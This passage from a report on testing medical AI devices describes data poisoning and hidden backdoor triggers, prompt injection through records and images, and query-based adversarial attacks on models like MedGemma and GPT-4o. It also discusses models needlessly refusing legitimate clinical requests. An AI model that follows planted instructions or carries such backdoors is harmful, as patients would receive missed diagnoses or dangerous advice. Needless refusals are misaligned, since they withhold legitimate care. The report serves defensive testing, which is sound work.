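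| The cloud connection fails during an analysis | It marks that scan "not analysed" | It shows the previous patient's result |
| A dose arrives 30 minutes late | It discards the dose and requests a new reading | It recommends the dose for an old glucose level |
| The model gives every scan the same score | A check with stored images fails and analysis stops | It continues to report normal scans |

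Testers should repeat each fault before start-up, while the device is waiting and in the middle of an analysis, since different code may handle each case. They record how long the warning takes, who sees it and what results appear in the meantime. If they disconnect the device from the cloud after 80 of 200 scans, the other 120 should be marked "not analysed". If five of those appear as "no bleeding", the device has failed the test, even if the other 115 are marked correctly.

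Chase and colleagues suggest storing some data locally so that a device can work through a cloud outage. Testers must then also check that an old stored result doesn't look like a new one. Finally, they restore the connection and check that the device analyses each waiting scan once and attaches every result to the right patient.

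## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A model can already be faulty when the manufacturer signs it, because ordinary training on poisoned data builds the fault into its weights.

### How altered examples change a model

If some of the training examples are poisoned, the total loss that developers reduce during training is

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(x′), y′) over the poisoned ones

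where x′ is a poisoned input and y′ is its label. The training algorithm treats both sums alike, so a large enough network can learn the attacker's examples as well as the genuine ones.

The simplest way to poison training data is to change the labels. If someone relabels 300 of 1,000 scans with small tumours as healthy, the model will tend to give small tumours lower scores and will miss some it would otherwise have flagged. A specialist who rereads the scans can find the wrong labels, and a correctly labelled test set can reveal the loss of sensitivity.

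An attacker can also alter the images and leave every label correct. For example, they could add a faint pattern to healthy scans and blur the features that normally identify healthy tissue, so the model relies on the pattern instead. A specialist checking the labels would find nothing wrong. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses the standard terms "clean-label" for this method and "dirty-label" for attacks that change labels.

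Either method can plant a backdoor that stays hidden until an input contains the trigger, such as the faint pattern. If the attacker later adds the pattern to a scan that shows a tumour, the model may classify the scan as healthy.

### Why an accuracy test can miss a backdoor

If q is the share of test images that contain the trigger, then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the trigger + q × accuracy with it

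A model with a hidden trigger might be right on 90% of ordinary X-rays but only 2% of X-rays that contain the trigger. If no test image contains the trigger, the model scores 90%, the same as a clean model. If one test image in 1,000 contained it, the score would still be 89.9%. Testing on another 10,000 ordinary X-rays wouldn't reveal the trigger.

Researchers use two test sets to study hidden triggers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses one unaltered set and one with the trigger stamped on every image outside the attacker's chosen class. A manufacturer facing a real attack can't make the second set because it doesn't know the trigger.

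### Backdoors in medical images and records

In the preprint *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) planted a backdoor in a small network that detects pneumonia. The training set had 4,708 chest X-rays, each only 28 pixels wide. Tamang added a white three-by-three-pixel square near the corner of some pneumonia images and relabelled them as normal.

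With 1% of the training set (47 images) poisoned, the network classified 98.9% of new pneumonia images with the square as normal, compared with 2.9% for networks trained on clean data. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9%, against 86.6% for the clean networks. Scaled to an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, the square would be more than 200 pixels across. A radiologist would see it but might mistake it for one of the markers that X-rays often carry.

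*Birds look like cars* (2025) used photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones to attack an interpretable network, which is designed to show the reasons for its answers. The attack used four different triggers, placed in randomly chosen corners of the images. The prediction changed for about 85% of the images with a trigger, so the interpretable design did not prevent the backdoor. This success rate counts any changed prediction, while Tamang counts only predictions of the answer the attacker wanted, a difference that matters when a model has more than two possible answers.

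A trigger can be a particular set of missing measurements. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* describes an attack of this kind on models that predict deaths from hospital records. Poisoning 0.4% of the records gave a 98% success rate against one simple model, while an earlier method, which added noise to the values, needed 3%. Hospital records often have gaps, so a routine quality check might accept the poisoned ones.

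### When hospitals train a model together

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without sending each other patient records. A central server sends out the current model, each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the change in weights (Δ), and the server averages the changes:

new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) ÷ n

A dishonest hospital can poison its own records or send the server a false weight change. Suppose 19 hospitals propose raising a weight by 0.01, and a twentieth proposes lowering it by 0.50. The average change is (0.19 − 0.50) ÷ 20, or about −0.016, so one hospital has made the server lower the weight instead of raising it. If the server used the median, it would raise the weight by 0.01.

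An attacker who knows the server uses the median can make smaller changes, within the range that honest hospitals produce, and repeat them over many rounds. A stricter server might reject honest contributions, because those from a children's hospital can differ from the rest more than the attacker's do.

*OptiGradTrust* (2025) cites the BatFL experiment, in which a single malicious hospital embedded subtle artefacts that caused a 98% misdiagnosis rate and evaded conventional defences. The 98% presumably applies only to images with the artefacts, since routine testing would expose a model that misdiagnosed almost everyone. Because this account is second-hand, it is weaker evidence than Tamang's measurements.

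Tests of the defences often assume many attackers. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) compares ways of combining participants' model updates when many participants are malicious, sometimes 40% or more, and measures both accuracy and attack success. Its datasets include standard image sets of handwritten digits and clothing. In a group of 20 hospitals, 40% would mean eight working together. A medical test should start with one malicious hospital and use data from hospitals with different scanners and patients, because those differences determine how well an attacker can hide.

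### Medical misinformation in training text

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on poisoning without a trigger, which aimed to make language models give false medical information to anyone who asked. According to TechSpot, the researchers started with The Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation, used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in copies of The Pile, and trained models on those copies. The models gave more false information on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

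The researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, while *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%. An increase is more useful than an overall error rate because a model trained on clean data also makes mistakes.

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. A benchmark can miss this kind of poisoning if few of its questions concern the false claims. Changing the instructions given to the models and training them further didn't solve the problem.

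A separate program worked better. It compared medical phrases in the answers with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, says the program caught 91.9% of the malicious content. It can protect patients even if nobody knows that the model is poisoned, but it can't verify claims about anything missing from the database.

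The researchers estimated that an attack on a version of LLaMA 2 trained on two trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) would take 40,000 false articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that an attacker must poison the same percentage of a larger training set.

### 250 documents

For some backdoors, the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

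Models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it when their training data included 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern for two other behaviours. They taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and they used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, to teach finished models to comply with harmful requests. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

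None of these behaviours was medical, and any clinician would notice gibberish. The researchers do not know whether a more complex behaviour, such as recommending a wrong dose only for certain patients, would take more poisoned documents. Extra training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive a commercial model's later stages.

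The finding also may not apply to misinformation without a trigger. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger phrase, so they contain little that conflicts with the backdoor. A false claim about a common drug, however, competes with the true statements about it, and a larger training set contains more of those.

### From laboratory results to hospitals

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues apply such results to medicine. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of the training set's size, that these attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time, and that detecting them commonly takes six to 12 months.

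They reviewed 41 studies and wrote eight hypothetical scenarios, but ran no attacks and collected no new data. They rate none of the scenarios as "high confidence". In one, about 250 poisoned images among a million make a program miss pneumonia in particular groups of patients. That number matches the result of Souly and colleagues, who taught language models to write gibberish. Making a program miss a disease in one group is a different task for a different type of model, and may require more or fewer poisoned examples.

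The evidence for images is also weaker than the paper's table suggests. The table lists 200 to 400 samples as enough to poison a vision transformer, but it cites a study from 2018, two years before vision transformers were introduced. Tamang's results don't settle how many images an attack needs either. The attack worked on two datasets at the lowest poisoning rate tested, 1%, which meant 47 X-rays in one and 500 photographs in the other. Abtahi and colleagues say that the detection times are expert judgement.

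The paper is more useful for showing who could add poisoned data. Technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators can do so with the access their normal jobs give them. A hospital that develops its own model is therefore not automatically safer than one that buys a product.

### Tracing data and searching for outliers

A provenance record for training data must also show who labelled each example. To test the record, testers can submit a batch of harmless, marked examples through an ordinary contributor's account, then ask the manufacturer to find the batch, remove it and name every model trained on it. Even a complete record can describe a false scan, because it relies on the contributor's honesty. The record is most useful once someone suspects a source.

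Outlier detection is a direct search for poisoned examples. Tamang tested two methods that use a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each image. Clustering divides each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it contains no more than 35% of the class. The spectral method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and gives high scores to the images furthest along it. Both rely on the poisoned images forming a distinct minority.

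| Training images | Share poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned images found by clustering | AUC of spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| Everyday photographs | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| Everyday photographs | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

In the last test, the poisoned images made up half of the class Tamang had moved them to, so neither group was likely to fall below the 35% limit. That would explain why clustering flagged nothing. Tamang has no explanation for the spectral method's failure.

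A detection method can also have a high AUC but perform poorly when few images are poisoned. In one X-ray run with 235 poisoned images, the spectral method had an AUC of 0.941, but only 31% of its 235 highest-scoring images were poisoned. Clustering raised no false alarms on clean X-rays, but on clean photographs it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two of the five runs.

Tamang didn't test the detectors against an attacker who knew about them. Such an attacker could design poisoned images whose activations resemble those of clean images, so the detectors would find no separate group.

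### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction doesn't need the training data. Testers choose an answer, t, and search for the smallest patch that makes the model give it for almost any image:

minimise Σ L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · |m|

Here p is the patch's pattern, m is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, |m| is the patch's area, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Testers repeat the search for every possible answer. If one answer needs a patch of 9 pixels and the others need about 80, they should investigate the first.

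The method assumes that the trigger is small and looks the same in every image. An attacker can avoid detection by spreading a faint pattern across the whole image or varying it from one image to the next. Many medical models also have only two possible answers, which leaves only one other patch size for comparison. A patch that changes a model's answers doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because Finlayson and colleagues made patches that reversed nearly every answer of models that nobody had poisoned.

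### Planted backdoors and retraining

To measure how well a detector works, testers train some models on clean data and others with known backdoors, then count the detector's correct detections and false alarms. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses ten clean and ten backdoored models. It uses the least poisoning needed for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time, so that unusually heavy poisoning doesn't make the backdoors easier to detect. But Tamang's results show that testers should try heavy poisoning too.

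Ten models is a small sample, so a detector that finds all ten backdoors could still have a true hit rate as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. The results also apply to real attacks only if attackers use similar triggers. In a better trial, a second team would have access to the detector and try to plant backdoors that it misses.

In a retraining check, the manufacturer trains the model again without one supplier's data and compares the two versions. If the supplier's labels were wrong, the retrained version may have better sensitivity. But a backdoor can remain hidden, because both versions give similar answers on ordinary test images. To catch it, the manufacturer would have to run both versions on new patients' images and investigate when their outputs differ. Abtahi and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring with several different models, but nobody has validated their version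 in a clinic.

The manufacturer can also try to weaken any backdoor by training the existing model further on trusted data. This depends on the trusted data being clean, and an attacker who expects the extra training can design a backdoor that survives it.

### Curated data and borrowed models

When a manufacturer buys a fixed set of scans from a few hospitals and has specialists label them, an attacker would need an insider at a hospital or labelling company, or access to a server like those running MONAI Label. The attacker would also have to act before training, possibly years before the device goes on sale. Triggering a backdoor would later require access to a patient's image, and an attacker with that access could often replace the image instead. Poisoning is possible in this case, but it is probably not an outsider's best option. The manufacturer also has the data it needs for every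 test described above.

Poisoning is more plausible when a manufacturer starts from another company's pretrained model. *DeBackdoor* (2025) explains that developers often use outside models, data or training services because they lack the resources to do everything themselves. One poisoned model could end up in many products. The manufacturer often can't examine the original training data, and so can't check where they came from or search them for outliers. The supplier may also be able to tamper with the model without poisoning any data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, while its performance on other medical tasks held up.

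Even a small add-on to a model can contain a backdoor. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (*BAPLe++*, 2026) studied learned prompts, which are short sets of numbers that adapt a large medical image model to a new task without changing its weights. A manufacturer might get one from a training service or a public website. An earlier study had planted backdoors in such prompts, and its attacks succeeded over 90% of the time. Khan and colleagues moved poisoned prompts between four models, using six sets of chest X-rays and tissue images, and found that the backdoors transferred unevenly.

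They also developed a repair, which uses a small set of trusted images to learn a new prompt that differs from the suspect one. It reduced the backdoor's effect more consistently than blurring or compressing the images. The repair is designed for faults in the prompt, so it may not help if someone poisoned the large model itself. A manufacturer that uses such a model should therefore keep some trusted images and plant several test backdoors in a laboratory copy to check whether its detector works on that model.

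## Tests of devices built on language models

A device built on a language model accepts whatever a patient types, and many different replies may be acceptable or dangerous. Its reply to the same input can also change from one run to the next, because the software usually picks each token at random from those the model rates as likely. Testers can more easily agree on the right answers for a program that grades retinal photographs, which accepts one kind of picture and gives one of a few answers.

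The model receives the device's own instructions as text, along with the patient's messages and records, so someone who can write in a record may be able to instruct the device. The model often belongs to another company, which can change or withdraw it. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raises similar concerns, and Mondaq adds that a manufacturer that can't see how such a model was built may struggle to trace an error to its source.

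### What patients can already use

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department confirmed to MedTech Dive that the FDA had still not authorised a generative AI device. Three months earlier, UpDoc (2026) had announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* suggests how both statements could be true. UpDoc's cloud software has a "conversation service" and a separate "clinical service". A healthcare provider sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing it, and the software calculates each dose from those settings. Later updates must keep this "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which always gives the same dose for the same inputs. The summary doesn't mention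 a language model or describe a test of one. Because the language model doesn't choose the dose, the FDA may not count UpDoc as a generative AI device.

This design limits what a misled model could do, much as GlucOS limits an untrusted dosing model. But patients can report their glucose by voice or text, and if the conversation service records 170 when a patient reported 70, the clinical service will correctly apply its rules to the wrong number. Testers should compare the values patients reported with the values used in the calculation.

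Other products are at earlier stages or outside FDA review. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status in 2026 to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft X-ray reports for radiologists. That status helps a company through development and review but doesn't allow it to sell the product. MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot exempts some products from authorisation while they collect data. One is a voice agent from Limbic that provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. General chatbots and most hospital administrative tools don't go through FDA review.

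Almost all published attacks were on general models, without the filters and fixed rules that a manufacturer might add. They measure how easily someone can mislead the model inside a device, but the finished device could be more or less resistant.

### Instructions hidden in a record or an image

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text or images that a language model reads and wrongly follows. Suppose a device summarises referral letters, and someone adds a line telling any AI system to leave out the patient's allergies, in grey type too pale for a doctor to notice at a glance. The device converts the whole letter to tokens and places them after the manufacturer's instructions in the same sequence. Developers can mark where the letter begins and train the model to ignore any instructions after that point, which it usually but not always does. Ordinary software can protect against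 this much more firmly by keeping commands and data in separate places.

The instruction can also be in a document the device looks up. Many systems search a library of guidelines or the web and add the best passages to the model's input. Anyone who can edit one of those pages could affect every patient whose question retrieves it. The instruction can also be a few words in a corner of a scan.

For prompt injection, an attacker mainly needs access to something the model will read. The attacker can write the instruction in plain language, without using gradients. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user deliberately persuades the model to break its rules, the user may be a patient who doesn't know that anyone has interfered.

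### Hidden words in cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, with three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They asked four general-purpose models to describe each image, with an instruction to report a healthy organ hidden in the written request, in the image itself or in the image before it. They ran each combination three times.

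| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The last column is roughly the difference between the other two, so it understates how often the attack worked on cancers the model would otherwise have found. GPT-4o found 78 of every 100 cancers without an attack and 11 with one. If the attack never helped the model find a cancer, it made the model miss 67 of those 78, or 86%.

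Pale or tiny text, which people are less likely to notice, worked about as well as bold text against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Pale text was much less effective against the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers when attacked with pale text, fewer than with no attack, which suggests that chance has a large effect on these figures. The paper reports 594 attacks in total, but its counts for the four models add up to 509. These were repeated attacks on the same 18 pictures, so they show little about how the results would vary across patients.

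Adding a request for ethical behaviour cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't significantly help the other three models.

### False captions in surgical video

Two members of that team also worked on a larger study of surgery, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). The study tested four models on 100 video clips and eight kinds of task, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a surgical sponge. The researchers put misleading instructions either in the written request or on the video itself.

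| Model | Accuracy without an attack | False text in the request | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Even brief text that appeared only near the start reduced accuracy, to 44% for o4-mini-high and 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. False text could also make a model report something that wasn't there. Qwen 2.5-VL correctly judged 70% of the clips without bleeding, but only 3% when a caption claimed there was bleeding.

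Removing all text from the picture as a defense would also remove the genuine equipment information that surgical screens often show. A false caption styled to look like this information fooled o4-mini-high as often as the obvious version did. On the bleeding clips, asking models to reason step by step raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

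### Where the 94.4% comes from

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*), Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) reported a widely quoted 94.4% success rate for prompt injection attacks. They simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a model, half with an attack and half without. Each half covered 12 medical situations, run three times per model on three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

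Each conversation had six turns. The researchers added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment at turn three, and counted the attack as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at turn four. The instructions used details of the patient's case to make less dangerous advice, such as red ginseng for diabetes, sound reasonable. For the most dangerous advice, such as thalidomide in pregnancy, they usually included invented studies or guidelines.

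The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations. It worked every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku. In another 108 conversations without an attack, only four produced an unsafe recommendation at the same point.

The paper also reports that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations (91.7%) for the most dangerous situations. But its table lists five such situations, which makes 45 conversations. The failed attacks described in the text fit 42 successes out of 45 (93.3%) for these situations and 33 out of 36 for the next level down. The researchers seem to have swapped the two results. The mistake hardly changes the conclusion, but it is in the paper's summary, where most readers will look.

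The researchers got the 94.4% by changing the patient's own message before it reached the model, as malicious software in a web browser might do. They didn't hide instructions in a medical record or a retrieved guideline, so the 94.4% doesn't show how often that would work. Someone who controls the browser may also find it simpler to change the reply on the patient's screen.

In October 2025, the team tried a revised attack on three larger models, using only the thalidomide situation and adding the instructions at the first turn. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. None of the models recommended it without the attack. This is good evidence that larger models were not immune, but at 95% confidence, five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 55%.

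The follow-up changed the models, the attack and its timing together, and the same team ran it, so it isn't an independent replication. Lee and colleagues share the full attack text only with journal editors and qualified reviewers. That makes misuse harder, but it also prevents most other researchers from repeating the same test.

### Attacks that use only queries

An attacker can make small changes to an image instead of adding words. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this on two sizes of Google's medical model MedGemma (4B and 27B) and a small general model, Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B. The attacker could submit images and see each model's scores for possible next tokens, but not its parameters.

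An attacker can use these scores to search for an image change that alters the model's answer, without needing a gradient. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, B, a probability of 62%. Slightly lightening a broad area of the image lowers that probability to 60%, while darkening the same area raises it to 64%, so the attacker chooses to lighten it. By repeating this with many patterns, the attacker may eventually make another answer more probable than B. The study used smooth, broad patterns that can look like the effects of ordinary image processing.

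The attacks made the models give wrong answers to more than 40% of the questions they had first answered correctly. This figure is fairer than some of the transfer results for ordinary image networks because it leaves out questions the models had already got wrong. The images included X-rays, tissue slides and ECGs. Attacks worked better when they could change colour as well as brightness.

The attack in this test relied on token scores, but most medical devices would show only a written answer. In the example, the attacker would see the answer B for all three images and wouldn't learn which change had helped. Attacks without scores exist, but they usually need many more queries. However, MedGemma is free to download, so an attacker who knew that a device used it could run the search on a private copy and then submit the finished image to the device.

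The multiple-choice format also makes success easy to define, because the model's answer changes from one letter to another. A device that drafts a radiology report might describe the abnormality correctly but misname it, or mention two possible diagnoses, so clinicians would have to read the report to decide whether the change could harm the patient. The 40% figure is best treated as support for the paper's conclusion that hiding a model's parameters doesn't protect it, not as an estimate for any product.

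### The Ohio State framework

Wang, Zhang and Yagemann (2025), of Ohio State University, propose a cheaper way to run such tests in *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security*. They group test cases by medical specialty and risk. Emergency medicine, pharmacology and psychiatry come first because mistakes there can kill quickly. Within each specialty, testers would try four attacks: asking for harmful information as part of a role-play, claiming to be a doctor, moving gradually from innocent to harmful questions, and trying to extract a patient's identity from records. The records are invented, so researchers don't need the ethical approval that using real ones would require.

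Replies are scored from one (complete refusal) to five (complete compliance). The attack success rate is the share of cases that score at least four. Under the framework, evaluators should also report confidence intervals and separate results for each level of risk.

The paper doesn't report any results or specify how many cases testers should run. The planned tests use GPT-2 and a smaller version of it, which both run on an ordinary computer. But OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and didn't train it to refuse harmful requests. It often continues a question with loosely related text, which is hard to rate on a scale from refusal to compliance. A manufacturer would therefore learn very little about a modern device from results for GPT-2.

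Wang and colleagues recommend a fixed random seed so that the software picks the same tokens each time. This lets others reproduce a result but hides the variation patients would encounter. The specialties and invented records are worth keeping. The scale needs a second score for medical harm, because full compliance with a request about ginseng would score five, while a hesitant recommendation of thalidomide might score three.

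### Repeated runs and whole conversations

Testers should measure variation by running the same case many times with the settings patients will have. If a device gives dangerous advice in 2% of runs, a tester who runs the case three times has a 94% chance of missing it. The tester needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Testers should also report how the failures are spread across cases. Suppose they run 100 cases ten times each and see 20 dangerous replies, a rate of 2%. These could be single failures in 20 different cases, or two cases that fail every time. In the second situation, the manufacturer has two specific faults to fix, and any patient who matches one of those cases is almost certain to get dangerous advice.

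A conversation can become more or less dangerous as it continues. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the patient asked about safety at turn five, and by turn six the number of attacked conversations containing the unsafe recommendation had fallen from 102 to 75, out of 108. For Claude 3 Haiku, it fell from 30 to 14. But in the opioid cases, ten of 36 conversations without an attack contained mildly inappropriate recommendations by turn six. Testers therefore need to compare attacked conversations with unattacked ones of the same length, or they may blame the attack for ordinary errors.

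Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering how to assess risk across realistic conversations. A realistic test would introduce an attack at different turns and let the simulated patient react to the device's replies. If the patient mentions an allergy only at the end, the device's advice should still account for it.

### Testing every way in

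A filter on the chat box offers no protection if the same instruction arrives in a referral letter. Testers first list everything that can reach the model:

| Input | Who might add an instruction |
|---|---|
| Typed or spoken message | The patient, or malicious software on the patient's device |
| Uploaded letter or test result | Anyone who wrote or handled the file |
| Shared medical record | Staff at any clinic that can write in it |
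| Retrieved guideline or web page | Anyone who can edit the source |
| Scan, photograph or video | An outside imaging centre, or someone on the network |
| Details stored with a scan | Anyone who can change the file |

Testers can begin with a harmless instruction, such as one to include a made-up word, and count how often the word appears in the output. This shows which inputs can carry instructions that the model follows. They then test instructions with medical consequences on a laboratory copy of the device, since a model may follow a harmless instruction and refuse a dangerous one. They also run each altered file without the instruction for comparison.

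If the device can order a blood test or update a record, testers need to check what it did as well as what it said, because it could reply politely and correctly but still place a wrong order.

### Who grades the harm

Before the test, Lee and colleagues had five clinicians, all co-authors, agree on a level of harm for each situation. This is better than treating all errors alike, but it doesn't grade the replies. A model that recommends thalidomide without comment could be assigned the same level of harm as one that mentions it and tells the patient to see a doctor first.

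A stronger method is to have clinicians in the relevant specialty grade each reply without knowing whether it followed an attack. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, records which studies involved clinicians in designing the tests, assessing the answers or both. One study it lists, on acid reflux advice, used clinicians who weren't gastroenterologists.

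A test with 1,000 conversations, each run ten times, produces too many replies for clinicians to read, so testers may use another language model as a judge to grade them. Agreement with clinicians is a poor measure of the judge when dangerous replies are rare. Suppose clinicians find 30 dangerous replies among 1,000. A judge that labels every reply safe matches the clinicians' grades 97% of the time. A second judge that catches 24 of the 30 and wrongly flags 40 safe replies matches only 95.4% of the time, but is far more useful. Testers should report how many dangerous replies the judge missed and how many safe ones it flagged.

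The same attack can also fool a judge. Clusmann and colleagues gave a second copy of each model the first copy's answer and the image, and told it to look for malicious content. This didn't significantly reduce successful attacks on the three models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hiding the altered image or record from the judge should help, but a reply may still repeat a false claim from it. For example, a judge could accept the invented studies from Lee and colleagues' attacks if a reply cites them. Using a different company's model as the judge reduces the chance of shared mistakes but doesn't rule them out.

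A language model can probably sort replies for human review, using a written list of what a safe answer must and must not include. The evidence doesn't support letting it make the final decision on medical harm. Clinicians should read every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest. In the example, the second judge passes 936 replies, six of them dangerous, and a random sample of 100 of these would miss all six about half the time. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the judge therefore needs a large sample. The FDA has asked for views on whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help monitor devices after they go on sale, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*.

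### Needless refusals

A device that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts only successful attacks. It couldn't give dangerous advice, but it would be useless, and a refusal can harm someone who needs urgent help.

Refusals have complicated the research. Clusmann and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images. In the surgical study, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted every video, but Qwen 2.5-VL withheld 7% of its outputs, and Zhang and colleagues calculated its accuracy from the rest. That accuracy was 70% without an attack. If the refusals were spread evenly, the model answered correctly on about 65% of all clips.

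Testers should include legitimate requests that resemble dangerous ones. Doctors prescribe thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, so a device for cancer specialists must discuss it. Lee and colleagues suspect that Claude 3 Haiku's refusals of requests involving thalidomide may have come partly from a keyword filter. Such a filter would also block a cancer specialist's questions about the drug, and an attacker might get around it by changing a word.

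### When the supplier changes the model

If the model runs on another company's servers, the manufacturer does not have the model file and cannot check its hash. It has to rely on the supplier's version number and its own tests. Innolitics notes that the FDA asks separately about updates to such models because the supplier, rather than the manufacturer, may make the change.

A newer model can perform better overall but worse at a task the device needs to do. In the surgical study, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro both with and without attacks. But on clips where the surgeon had only partly exposed the anatomy before cutting, its accuracy without an attack was 40%, compared with 67% for the older model. This group had only ten clips, so the difference is uncertain, but a manufacturer would need to investigate it before switching to the newer model.

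The manufacturer should therefore keep a fixed set of conversations, images and attacks, and run the old and new models on all of them. It should repeat the test when it changes its instructions to the model, the documents the device searches or the filters, since any of these can alter the replies. It also needs some new attacks each time, because developers may have adjusted the device until it passed the old ones.

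UpDoc's clearance includes a plan for future changes. According to the FDA letter, changes consistent with the plan don't need a new application. The plan has six categories, including new types of insulin, new languages and new ways to enter data. None of them explicitly includes replacing the language model.

The supplier may not wait for the manufacturer to finish these tests. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a supplier could discontinue a model or restrict its use in healthcare. The manufacturer can require notice of such changes in its contract and test a second model in advance. If neither model is both available and approved, a device like UpDoc could turn off the conversation and let patients enter their readings by hand.

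## How test results are scored and reported

Hospital buyers and safety reviewers have to judge a device from tests they did not run, so they need enough detail to check the result. Suppose a device detects a disease in scans from 190 of 200 people who have it. The testers then alter the scans to hide the disease from the device, and it misses 60 of those 190 as well as the ten it missed before.

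### One test, three success rates

The attack cuts the device's sensitivity from 95% (190 of 200 diseased scans) to 65% (130 of 200). It could only cause new misses among the 190 scans the device had read correctly, so the most direct success rate is 60 new misses ÷ 190, or 31.6%. Dividing by all 200 diseased scans gives 30%, which equals the drop in sensitivity in percentage points.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses a different formula for each type of attack. If the attacker wants any wrong answer, the success rate is the share of inputs the model first got right that it gets wrong after the attack, which here is 60 ÷ 190, or 31.6%. If the attacker wants one particular answer, the rate is the share of all inputs that end with that answer. When that answer is "healthy", the ten scans the device had already missed also count as successes, so the rate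 is 70 ÷ 200, or 35%. A report that gives the counts (200, 190 and 60) lets readers calculate either rate.

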